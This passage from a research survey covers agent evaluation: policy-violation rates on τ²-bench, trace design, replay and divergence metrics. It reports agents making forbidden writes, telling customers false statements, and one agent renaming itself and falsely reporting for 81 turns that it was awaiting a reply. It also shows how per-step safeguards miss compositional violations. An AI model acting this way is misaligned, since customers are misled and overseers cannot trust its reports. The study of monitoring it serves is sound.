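Six models each made 200 runs on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Depending on the model, near misses occurred in 4% to 8.5% of all runs, or 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a write, including failed ones. Dividing the near misses by the number of passing runs gives about 7% to 16%.

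These rates are uncertain for two reasons. Agents most often skipped looking up the flight's status, which uses a tool that Rabinovich and colleagues added to the benchmark, although a flight search could supply the same fact. The rates also depend on which model writes the code that searches the runs for lookups. One team member labeled about 400 runs by hand, and two language models then each wrote a version of the code. Claude Sonnet 4's version reproduced the labels exactly and gave a near-miss rate of 7%. GPT-5.1-Codex's version missed lookups that agents had made, and gave rates of 17% and 20% for the same two sets of runs.

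The rates are much higher when a policy prescribes a long sequence of steps. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examined τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the agent must diagnose a fault before proposing a fix, get the customer's consent, and verify the result. Two of the researchers listed the required steps and their order for each task. A GPT-5.4 agent without extra guidance met every applicable requirement in only 35.4% of its passing runs, which works out to 28 of 79.

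The agent still met 86.4% of the individual requirements in those runs. If a run had seven independent requirements and the agent met each with that probability, it would meet all seven only about 36% of the time. Any measure that fails a run for a single lapse will give high failure rates on long procedures, even when the agent gets most steps right.

### A study with almost no violations

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Yu trained small open models to follow written policies, using a program to judge their tool calls. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, 95% to 99% of the successful runs had no violations.

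The program applied 16 hand-written rules to writes, including a rule that each write needs its own confirmation from the customer. Most forbidden writes leave the wrong final database, so a run that contains one usually fails the benchmark. Yu argues that a policy check generally adds most where success does not already imply compliance, and treats the airline tasks as a boundary case. The high figure is therefore good evidence that the endpoint score catches forbidden writes, but it provides little evidence about false statements or skipped lookups, which can leave the database intact.

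Yu's main experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the tool results. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so a run can more easily succeed without being compliant. Even so, most successful runs were clean. A program can also overcount violations. In 26 of the 71 successful runs with a call that the program would have refused, that call was a write the user had requested.

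### Why the figures differ so much

The five customer-service results line up roughly by how much each group counted:

| Study | What counts as a violation | Who or what decides | Passing runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | A write that breaks one of 16 rules | Program | 1–5% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A write without a required lookup | Program | About 7–16% |
| Cao and colleagues | A failure on any of six checks of actions and statements | LLM judge | 27–78% |
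| Kang and colleagues | A missing or misplaced step in a telecom procedure | Requirements written by researchers | 65% |
| Sharma and colleagues | A breach of any extracted rule or predicted plan | LLM judge | 83% |

The models also differ between rows, so the rows aren't a controlled comparison. Under identical checks, Cao and colleagues found a rate nearly three times as high for Mistral as for GPT-5.

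The gap between the programs and the LLM judges comes more from what each can check than from judges' mistakes. Judges do make mistakes, but a false-alarm rate of about 5% is too low to explain the difference between Yu's figures and those of Cao and colleagues. A program can test whether a call was allowed or a lookup took place, but detecting a misleading summary of the refund rules usually requires a reader. For Kimi and Mistral, false statements about the policy or the data made up more than half of the violations in the airline runs.

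A program that looks only at writes can also check some policies more fully than others. Kang and colleagues sorted the requirements of each τ²-bench policy by hand. Of the airline's 43 requirements, 14 can be checked from the details of the write alone, 27 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, and only 2 prescribe an order of actions. In telecom, 27 of the 50 requirements prescribe an order. Kang and colleagues also prove that a safeguard which acts only when the agent attempts a write can guarantee a proper run only if every possible first violation is a write, because later checks can't undo an earlier breach. When they added such a safeguard to the telecom agent, 21 of its 88 passing runs met every requirement, which was no improvement on 28 of 79 without it.

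Checks on single steps can miss violations even when they cover every step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass each check but still break the policy, because the policy applies to several steps together. Suppose a company requires a director's approval for purchases above £1,000. One agent clears an order for £900, and a later agent adds delivery and insurance that bring it to £1,100. If the total was only checked before the additions, every step passes its own check. For policies like this, the violation rate found by step-by-step checks is a lower bound.

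The benchmark's scoring explains the rest of the spread. A forbidden cancellation normally makes the final database wrong, so few such runs pass, whereas a wrong departure time doesn't affect anything the benchmark compares. The scoring still misses some forbidden actions. Cao and colleagues list a passing Mistral run in which the agent changed a flight's destination against the policy, and another in which it cancelled a booking for a reason the policy doesn't accept.

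The evidence suggests that in shop and airline tasks, a few per cent of passing runs make forbidden writes and roughly 7% to 16% make writes without a required lookup. If false statements and ignored wishes also count, a reasonable estimate is about a quarter of passing runs for a model like GPT-5 and more than half for weaker models. In long telecom procedures, the share can exceed half even for a stronger model. The 83% figure is a poor estimate of serious misconduct because it mostly reflects violations of a rule about message format. All of these figures come from tests with simulated customers in one family of benchmarks, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026.

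## What would a trace have to record?

Researchers could find skipped lookups and false statements in τ-bench runs because the saved transcripts include the conversation, the tool calls and their results. A thinner log would have hidden many of these faults. How much a trace has to contain depends on the questions people will ask about the run:

| Question | What to record | What is lost without it |
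|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Its full input at each step, after any shortening | Whether it ignored a warning or never received it |
| Who acted next, and who chose? | Each routing choice and the agents available | Whether the coordinator or a specialist went wrong |
| What did each tool do? | Name, arguments, result, success or failure | Wrong values inside successful calls |
| What did agents store and reuse? | Memory reads and writes, with an ID for each item | How a bad value passed between agents |
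| What changed outside the run? | Every write, with the values before and after | Side effects that the agent later reversed |
| What did the agent tell the user? | Every message, separate from tool calls | False statements and broken promises |
| What interrupted the run? | Retries, timeouts and halts, with their causes | Whether the agent or the harness failed |
| What did it cost? | Tokens and time for each event | Where the extra cost arose |
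| What was the setup? | Versions and settings of the model, prompts, tools and environment | Whether two runs are comparable |
| Which rules applied? | The policy, permissions and active safeguards | Whether an unusual step was a violation |
| Where did each output come from? | Links to the earlier items that went into it | Where an error began |
| How did the run end? | The final answer or state, and what produced it | Whether any agent gave the answer |

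A narrow question may need only a few of these fields. In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David ran a small team of agents 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. They reduced each run to a list of which agent called which tool, and when. These lists were enough to show that the manager agent did arithmetic itself in most runs, although it was instructed to delegate and never call tools.

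The list also showed the calculator agent using a tool for parentheses, although the formula has none. The researchers had to return to the fuller logs to explain this, and found that the model had added parentheses around parts of the formula.

To distinguish intended variation from accidents, they also needed the agents' instructions. After a division, sometimes the calculator did the addition and sometimes the manager did. The instructions put addition after division, so that order was intended, but they didn't mention any switch between agents.

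### What structural signatures leave out

Mazhar and colleagues logged five main types of event in their experiment with damaged files: the coordinator's choice of the next agent, a tool call, a write to shared memory, an agent's output and the final outcome. Four other types cover memory reads, search results shown to an agent, tool failures and halts. The log entry for each output also lists the earlier items that the output depended on.

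The structural signatures drop much of this record, including timestamps, wording, tool call results and the coordinator's reasons for choosing an agent. This makes the comparison less noisy, but a tool call that returns wrong figures looks the same as one that returns the right ones.

The contents of the signatures aren't entirely clear. The published schema lists tool parameters and memory entry IDs among the fields used for comparison, but its caption excludes IDs and wording. Two web searches with different queries might therefore count as the same step or as different ones. A benchmark that publishes signatures would have to specify which fields they include. It would also have to keep the full record, because the record can't be reconstructed from the signatures.

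Even the full schema has no event type for a change to an outside system or a message to a user. This matters little for GAIA, where the agents mostly read a file and return an answer, but a customer-service benchmark would need both event types.

### What each agent was shown

Many logs mainly record agents' outputs, but explaining a failure often requires their inputs too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 68 of these, the transcript contained evidence that the agents were mistaken before the failure appeared. In 41 of the 68, an agent received that evidence as input, but no agent mentioned it.

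An investigator who had only the agents' outputs couldn't tell whether the evidence had reached them. They would need to know this to choose a repair, because an agent that overlooks a warning needs a different fix from a coordinator that fails to pass it on.

These counts are approximate because Claude, Anthropic's model, read each transcript and filled in a 38-field form, and no one measured how far human annotators would have agreed. But each field that names a step points to a specific place in the transcript, so readers can check individual cases.

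A trace has to cover safeguards as well as agents. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested automatic checks that examine the evidence before an agent changes a customer's records. The checks worked from a digest of the conversation. In the cases Im traced, the digest had left out the order status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity, so the checks rejected valid requests. The trace has to include the digest because someone reading only the full conversation would see the proof of identity and be unable to explain the rejection.

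### Separating reads, writes and messages

Cao and colleagues, whose method found corrupt successes in τ-bench, describe ordinary agent logs as "semantically lossy". Such logs list the tool calls in order but don't relate them to what the agent told the customer or to the policy. The researchers propose a *procedure-complete* trace, which has four parts at every step:

- the state of the database and of the session, such as whether the customer has logged in
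- what the agent could observe, meaning the policy and tool descriptions, the tool results and the conversation so far
- the agent's actions
- the user's actions.

The trace records reads, writes and messages separately because each carries a different risk. A read can expose data that the agent had no right to see, a write may be hard to reverse, and a message can mislead the customer.

Suppose an agent sends the message "I've cancelled your booking" without cancelling it. In a log that mixes messages with actions, a careless count might include this as a cancellation. If the trace records messages and actions separately, a program can look for a matching write and find none. The other consistency checks depend on the same separation.

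The word "complete" is slightly too strong. Cao and colleagues applied their checks to τ-bench transcripts that already contained the messages and tool calls, so the separation mainly organised existing information. It would add more where a tool's name doesn't show whether the tool changes anything. For example, a coding agent might use the same command line to read a file and to delete one, so a recorder would have to compare the files before and after each command to classify it.

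Recording writes separately also makes long traces easier to search. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 201 events in the log, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so someone who filtered for writes would see most of the problem immediately.

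### When an event counts as executed

A log can also contain steps that never happened. An agent may report doing a check that it skipped, or a harness may mark a stage as finished because the run moved on. Im's format, policy_event_trace, stores one record per conversation. The record lists each safeguard as disabled, skipped, executed or not reached, along with how the conversation ended and whether a write went through. A safeguard counts as executed only if its entry includes an evidence reference to a session, a tool call, a stored item or a checkpoint.

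Im also fixed in advance which tasks count towards each measure, regardless of how the runs ended. Otherwise, a run that skipped a required check but finished smoothly might be left out of the count of runs that needed one.

The evidence rule would also be useful for final answers. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents with a central coordinator. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinator, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. If the harness had needed to cite an agent's output for every final answer, it would have had nothing to cite in these 25 runs. The findings from the log search don't depend on Claude's annotations, because it was a text search of the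 raw logs.

An evidence reference shows that an item exists, but doesn't show that it justifies the step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can influence an action without supporting it. A recorder can log possible influences automatically, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually requires a reader.

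### Finding where an error began

A provenance link records which earlier items went into an output. These links matter because errors often begin well before anyone can see them. In the 95 failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its symptom, with a range of two to eight. At each hop, an agent reused the faulty information. Typically, a false belief in one agent's notes passed to another agent in a message and then led to an action.

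The distance in steps varied more. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the median was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the maximum was 126. Invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, though there were only ten misread observations.

People who label failures by hand often pick a step after the error's origin. In 37 of the 88 runs, the origin came before the step that Who&When's annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. The annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. But a label for the decisive step may not identify the source of the error.

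The first divergence point has a similar limitation. It shows where the perturbed run first took a different path, but the faulty data may have entered several steps earlier. Mazhar and colleagues recorded the links needed to search further back and left that analysis to future work.

A simplified version of the fast-food example shows how the search could work. Suppose cell C7 of the spreadsheet contains 1,648, but the tool reads it as 1,948. The total comes out 300 too high, at 90,006 instead of 89,706. The relevant part of the trace might look like this:

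```
{"event": 1, "type": "tool_result", "tool": "open_spreadsheet",
 "success": true, "output": "cell_C7", "value": 1948,
 "made_from": ["sales.xlsx/C7"]}

{"event": 2, "type": "memory_write", "agent": "data_analyst",
 "output": "food_total", "value": 90006,
 "made_from": ["cell_B2", ..., "cell_C7", ...]}

{"event": 3, "type": "task_outcome", "agent": "answer_writer",
 "output": "answer", "value": "90006.00",
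 "made_from": ["food_total"]}
```

The query starts from the answer and works backwards:

```
to_check = [answer]
for each item in to_check:
    report the item if its value does not follow from its sources
    add the item's recorded sources to to_check
```

The answer matches the stored total, so the agent that wrote it made no mistake. The total matches the sum of the recorded cells, so the arithmetic was right. Cell C7 doesn't match the file, so the query returns event 1. Comparing signatures would not reveal the error, since a clean run would have the same three events with the same tools and success flag.

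This example is easier than most real cases. Its links go down to single cells. Many recorders would store the whole table as one item, so the query could show only that something in the table was wrong. The example also requires a copy of the original file.

Links through a language model are less exact. If Python code adds up twenty cells, the recorder can determine which cells it used. If a model reads a ten-page report and writes a sentence, the recorder can show only that all ten pages were in the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call these *candidate* links in their survey, meaning that the content may have contributed to the output.

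A trace can also link a value to the wrong source. Mazhar and colleagues describe a perturbation that leaves a value intact but changes its citation from cell B13, where it came from, to B12. They suggest ranking the possible origins, then testing them by changing or removing one item and rerunning the workflow. Even this may not identify a single cause if the input contained several related items.

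### How current standards compare

The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI define shared names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens, so different monitoring products can read the same logs.

These conventions have no current version number of their own. OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection in June 2026 and marked the old definitions as deprecated in version 1.42.0, according to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*. On August 21, the new collection still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Anyone who uses the conventions in a benchmark would therefore have to specify which copy they used.

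An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. Each span represents one operation, such as a model call, and records when it started and ended, whether it succeeded, and which operation started it. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions added more for AI: tool definitions and details of tool calls in version 1.38, document searches in 1.40, and whole workflows and a count of reasoning tokens in 1.41. Together with the basic span, these additions cover much of what a trace needs to record about tools, cost and timing.

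None of the additions on Greptime's list separates reads from writes, records the rules in force, or links an output to the data behind it. The link between a span and its parent doesn't record provenance either. In the fast-food run, the coordinator might start both the agent that opens the spreadsheet and the agent that writes the answer. Their spans would then have the same parent, and nothing would show that the answer depended on the spreadsheet.

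Developers can add their own fields, but two teams may name or define them differently. Even the standard fields take work to fill in. OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in a blog post that someone has to map each agent framework's operations to the conventions, test the mapping, and maintain it as the framework changes.

### What recorded reasoning can't show

Before calling a tool, models often write a few sentences about what they plan to do. A trace should keep this text, but it can't include reasoning that the model's provider withholds. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or just a token count. The count can show that a model spent unusually long on a step, but not what it considered.

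A full text may not explain the action either. The model generates its explanation like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what drove the choice of tool. In a study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, Claude labelled 43 of the 95 failed runs with "reasoning-action mismatch", a category for agents whose actions don't fit their stated reasoning. Because a model assigned the labels and all the runs were failures, the figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

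The label also covers only mismatches that a reader can see. If an agent chose a supplier because its name came first in a list, but wrote that the supplier had the best reviews, the agent would look consistent as long as the reviews were good. To find out what drove the choice, a researcher could reorder the list and run the agent again several times. If the agent kept choosing whichever supplier came first, list position would explain the choice better than the reviews it cited.

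### Replaying a run

Such tests would be easier if researchers could repeat a run exactly and change one thing. They usually can't with models that run on a provider's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that outputs can vary even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can slightly change the result, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A model run locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, did replay exactly.

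Providers also update their models, and the websites and databases that agents use keep changing. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats a repeat of the same prompt a month later as "a new experiment".

The alternative is to record everything that came from outside the agent and play it back. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that does this. A proxy between the agent and the network saves every request and response, including those of the model. During a replay, the tool blocks the network and returns the saved responses. In 250 replays of five workloads, it reproduced the recorded runs with a fidelity of 1.0, the maximum, and cut the median time per step by 98.3%.

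This result shows that the agent's software behaves the same way when it receives the same responses, but the replay never calls the model, so it doesn't show that the model would give those responses again. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly describes replay as a test of internal consistency, which doesn't establish that the outside world hasn't changed.

Replay also fails if the record omits something that affected the run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a fixed task, code and configuration, and a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run's state. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that replay will reproduce network delays or clock time, so a step that checks the time of day could behave differently. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that detects such steps and identifies the event responsible,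 and a more permissive mode that allows them.

Replay is harder when researchers change the agent's input, as in the experiments with damaged spreadsheets. The agent may make a tool call that the original run never made, so the record has no response to return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that an experiment needs an explicit rule for such calls. For instance, the experiment could run the tools on a frozen copy of the environment. If the agent can modify that copy, the experimenters should also restore it between attempts.

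A partial replay is often the most practical choice. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replay chosen parts of a run from the record and execute the rest live with new code. They tested this on six recorded failures. Each test failed when the code still had the fault and passed when the code had a safeguard or only a harmless change. The tests used simulated model responses, so the results are stronger evidence about the recording method than about how real models would behave after the switch to live execution. A researcher studying fragility would have to repeat the live part many times, because the model could respond differently each time.

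### Storage and personal data

Recording takes little time. Chawla and Koul measured 23 microseconds per recorded interaction, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Storage can be a larger problem, because each step's input usually includes everything that came before. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, its inputs total about five million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A recorder can store each item once and, for each step, list the IDs of the items in its input. This preserves each step's full input in much less space.

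A full trace of a customer-service run may also contain names, addresses and payment details. Deleting them can remove evidence an auditor needs, such as the address to which the agent sent a parcel. One compromise is to keep sensitive values in a separate store, with restricted access and a deletion date, and leave only references to them in the trace. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues lists auditing that protects privacy as an open problem, and found few systems with any reported protection against someone altering a trace afterwards.

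## How is the difference between two runs measured, and how much of it is noise?

With full traces, researchers can compare two runs event by event. Mazhar and colleagues summarized each comparison between a clean and a perturbed run as a divergence score from 0 to 1. The score depends on which events count as the same and on the length of the runs. It can also be well above 0 when nothing was changed between the runs, because agents don't always take the same steps each time.

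### Aligning two traces

The divergence is based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Spelling checkers apply it to letters. Mazhar and colleagues apply it to structural signatures, and divide by the length of the longer trace:

divergence = edit distance / number of events in the longer trace

Suppose an agent has to add up a restaurant's food sales, using one file of sales and a second file that lists which items are drinks. In the clean run it reads the sales file, reads the menu, runs Python and answers. In a perturbed run it also checks a figure before running Python. A standard method, the Wagner–Fischer algorithm, compares the runs by filling in a table. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the clean run up to that row into the perturbed run up to that column:

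| | Start | Sales | Menu | Check | Python | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Sales** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Menu** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Python** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Answer** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first row and column simply count up, because it takes three insertions to turn nothing into three events. Every other cell takes the cheapest of three options:

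- the cell above plus 1, which deletes an event
- the cell to the left plus 1, which inserts one
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two events differ and plus 0 if they match.

The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, here 1. The longer run has five events, so the divergence is 1/5, or 0.2.

The program finds which events correspond by tracing back from that cell through the choices that produced it. Here it pairs the four shared events and leaves the check unpaired. The first divergence point is the earliest place in this alignment where the signatures differ, which here is the third event of the perturbed run. Mazhar and colleagues also record the kind of difference, such as a different agent or tool.

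They divide the position by the length of the trace, and suggest that a typical value below 0.1 points to trouble reading the file and one above 0.3 points to trouble in later reasoning. These bands are too fine for short runs. In a nine-event trace where the first event is at position 0, only a change in the first event gives a value below 0.1, and a change in the fourth event or later gives a value above 0.3.

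The alignment can also be ambiguous. If the clean run calls Python once and the perturbed run calls it twice in a row, either of the perturbed run's two calls could be the extra one, so the first divergence could be at the third or the fourth event. A benchmark would need a fixed rule for breaking such ties.

The unit of comparison matters even more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines first divergence as the first token that differs between runs. By this measure, repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens. But a different word in the agent's opening remarks would count as divergence, even if the agent then made the same tool calls.

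### Three distances worked out

The restaurant example can be changed in three ways:

| Change to the four-event run | Edits | Longer trace | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs Python five more times | 5 insertions | 9 events | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| It reads the menu before the sales file | 2 substitutions | 4 events | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| The tool misreads a sales figure, and the total is wrong | 0 | 4 events | 0 |

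Reading the two files in the opposite order doesn't change the answer, because neither reading depends on the other. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a method for training tool-using agents, gives the same kind of case as an example of equally valid runs. But edit distance has no operation for a swap, so it counts the change as two edits. A variant that counts a swap of two neighbouring events as one edit would give 0.25.

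The misread figure causes the only wrong answer of the three and has the lowest divergence. The measure reflects changes in structure, not harm.

The divergence of zero also depends on what the signatures include. The published schema lists the answer among the fields used for comparison. If the signatures included it, the wrong total would count as one substitution, and the divergence would be 0.25. But Mazhar and colleagues report a divergence near 0 for silent corruptions, which suggests that they left the answer out of the signatures.

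The measured difference also depends on run length. Five extra Python calls in a 40-event run would give 5/45, or about 0.11, although they add as much work as in the short run. The same value can therefore come from a long detour in a long run or a single extra step in a short one.

### What other measures ignore

Every way of comparing runs has to ignore something, or no two runs would ever match. The main alternatives differ in what they leave out:

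| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance on signatures | The order of events | What the agents read and wrote |
| Action frequencies | The share of each type of action | Order, and the length of the run |
| Argument overlap | The details passed to each tool | What the tools returned |
| Graph of valid routes | Each step with the recorded routes | Differences between recorded routes |
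| Content change | What each agent received and produced | Tool order and cost |

Rabanser and colleagues use both of the first two. They compare action order with the formula above and action frequencies with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs have the same mix of actions and, measured in bits, 1 if they have no action in common. Swapping the two files gives 0, and so would doing everything twice, because neither changes the mix. The five extra Python calls give only about 0.13.

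When agents ran each GAIA and τ-bench task five times, they were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions, a pattern called "what but not when". The formulas determine the direction of this gap. Changing the mix always requires edits to the sequence, and so does reordering, but reordering doesn't change the mix. The frequency score therefore can't be lower than the order score for the same pair of runs, so only the size of the gap is informative.

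Argument overlap captures some of the content that a structural comparison misses. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures it for two calls at the same step by dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values across both. If one run searches for "Alice" and the other for "Bob", the structure matches but the arguments don't. The method pairs calls by step number without first aligning the runs, so one extra call at the start can mismatch every later pair and lower the overlap, even if all the later arguments are the same.

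A measure of content could catch the misread sales figure. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, which compares each agent's inputs and outputs in a clean run and a perturbed one. A language model scores each difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. As in the GAIA experiment, the clean run doesn't have to be correct.

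REPA uses these scores to estimate how each agent passes errors on. In a simplified case with one scale, suppose an agent's input changes by 0.6 and its output by 0.3, so it passes on half the error. If the next agent passes on 80% of what it receives, the final change should be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.24. REPA does this with four scales at once and adds up the contributions from every route through the workflow. Across the test conditions, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final change directly.

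A large content change can also be an improvement, as when an agent corrects a mistake in the clean run, so Yu and colleagues score the severity of errors separately. Their method also needs matching agents in both runs, which are easy to find in the workflows they tested because the connections were fixed. If a coordinator reroutes the work, an agent may act in only one run, and its output then can't be compared with anything. For such teams, using edit distance and content scores together would work better than using either alone.

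### Is one reference path fair?

A common objection to comparing traces is that it penalises agents for finding a different valid solution. *DynSTEER* (2026) raises this objection to existing evaluators, most of which compare a run with a single reference path even though many tasks have several valid solutions. In the example of the swapped files, a grader that subtracted the divergence from a perfect score would take off half the marks for a change that made no difference.

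The objection is stronger when the clean run is used to grade an agent than when it is used to measure change. Mazhar and colleagues use the clean run to find out what changed after a perturbation, not as the right way to do the task, and they warn against treating divergence alone as a sign of failure. But the clean run is only one of the routes the agent might have taken. If an agent alternates between two good routes, a perturbed run can differ from its clean run by chance.

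*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, records several valid routes through each task. It collects multiple human demonstrations and merges them into a graph similar to GraceBench's app maps. An agent's action is valid if it roughly matches one recorded for the current screen. A tap can land up to 50 pixels away from the recorded one, and typed text needs only an approximate match.

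*AgentLens* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, building a reference by merging runs that passed the tests. It counts searches with two different command-line tools as the same action if they look for the same thing. It leaves the run being evaluated out of the reference, because that run would otherwise match perfectly.

These graphs remove the penalty only for recorded routes, and they can also make bad routes look acceptable. About half of the successful phone runs in GraceBench contained a deviation or a loop, and a graph built from such runs would accept the same deviations and loops in later runs. Merging passing runs therefore works best if someone first removes the ones that passed by luck.

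*TRACEGRAPH* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pools successful and failed runs from five models, without choosing good runs in advance, and groups similar steps into regions. It then marks the regions where successful or failed runs concentrate. Two runs can be compared by the regions they visit. To check the grouping, human annotators judged whether pairs of steps were similar. They said yes for 85% of pairs from the same region, but also for 40% of pairs from different regions, so moving to a new region doesn't always mean that the agent did something different.

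Another reply is to drop the reference path. *TIER* (2026) rewards agents in training for properties that a program can check from the run: correct format, valid arguments, successful calls and a correct answer. A run with all four gets full marks, whatever its route. According to the paper, rewards based on a reference path failed on tasks that combine many tool calls, because they penalised valid alternatives. This is good evidence that the objection matters in practice, at least for training. But a reward of this kind can't detect a detour made of successful calls, such as the five extra Python runs.

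*EnvFactory* combines the approaches. Its reward is a weighted sum of how well the tool calls and the final database each match a reference, minus a penalty for long runs. The weights determine how much reward an unusual but successful route loses, and the formula gives no basis for choosing them.

### Does a metric fall in proportion to the damage?

A divergence of 0.4 should mean more disruption than 0.2, and ideally about twice as much. *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether metrics have this property when applied to written plans. The work grew out of a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into step-by-step plans. Engineers approve each plan, but an updated model or prompt can produce a different one, and the engineers then have to decide whether the difference matters.

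The researchers altered each of 4,973 reference plans in three ways, by deleting, merging or rewording steps. They applied each change to 10%, 30% and 50% of the steps, which gave 44,757 variants. The ideal score was 1 minus the share of steps deleted or merged, so it stayed at 1 when steps were only reworded.

The table shows how much each score fell per unit of damage. A value of 1 means that deleting another 20% of the steps lowers the score by 0.2.

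| Metric | Deleted steps | Merged steps | Reworded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Structural match | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Agreement in order (Kendall's τ) | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

Two metrics based on shared words also fell steeply, but they did so for harmless rewording as well as for missing steps.

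The declines behind these averages were uneven. The LLM judge's score dropped sharply between 10% and 30% deletion and then hardly moved, so it barely distinguished moderate from severe damage. BERTScore even rose, from 0.68 to 0.72, when deletions increased from 30% to 50%. It compared only as many steps as the shorter plan had, so after heavy deletion it mainly compared the opening steps, whose positions had changed least.

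The damage percentages are also approximate. The median plan had six steps, and the researchers rounded up the number of steps to change, so at the "10%" level they changed one step of six, or 17%.

The experiment tested seven metrics, but normalised edit distance was not among them. Its formula gives exactly 0.3 for removing three of ten steps but 3/13, or 0.23, for adding three steps to ten, so it understates additions. The experiment didn't cover added, repeated or reordered steps, which make up most detours. It also used plans that nobody had executed, and it defined severity as the share of steps changed, so deleting a step that makes a backup counts the same as deleting one that prints a greeting.

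The results are most useful as a warning against basing alert cut-offs on average scores. Kanda and colleagues do this for several alerts, including one that triggers when the structural match falls below 0.75. Such cut-offs are unreliable because about half of the individual plans at a given level of damage lie on the wrong side of the average. The alert for missing steps did not catch 41.6% of plans that had lost 30% of their steps, and false alarms reached 21.5% for plans with harmless rewording. It would be better to base cut-offs on the whole spread of scores when nothing is wrong.

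### How much do identical runs differ?

For traces, the noise floor is the divergence between two runs of the same task when neither is perturbed. Mazhar and colleagues measured it on 20 of their tasks, running each five times at temperature 0. The median divergence was 0.0 and the mean was 0.0501. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, was 0.1173.

The clean pairs vary more than their median divergence of 0 suggests. Divergence can't be negative, so the lower quartile is also 0 and the upper quartile is 0.1173. At least half of the pairs took identical paths, but a quarter differed by 0.1173 or more. If any difference had counted as a changed path, between a quarter and a half of the clean pairs would have qualified. Perturbed runs changed path in 80.2% of cases, so noise can't account for most of the effect, though it could account for many of the small divergences.

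Other studies also found substantial variation at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 software problems, using three models in two harnesses and running each configuration on the full set ten times. The best and worst of the ten pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation of the ten rates, and it cut one model's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Researchers who set the temperature to 0 to get cleaner comparisons may therefore be studying a weaker agent that is no more consistent.

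Outcomes also vary from run to run. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents on web development, includes two sets of runs that were equivalent up to the end of the first attempt. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%. Experiments like the one on GAIA therefore need a noise floor for outcomes as well as for paths.

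In Yagubyan's study, six models ran at temperature 1.0, the ordinary setting in which models sample their words more freely. Each model did 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The average similarity of the tool sequences was 0.87, or a divergence of 0.13. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69.

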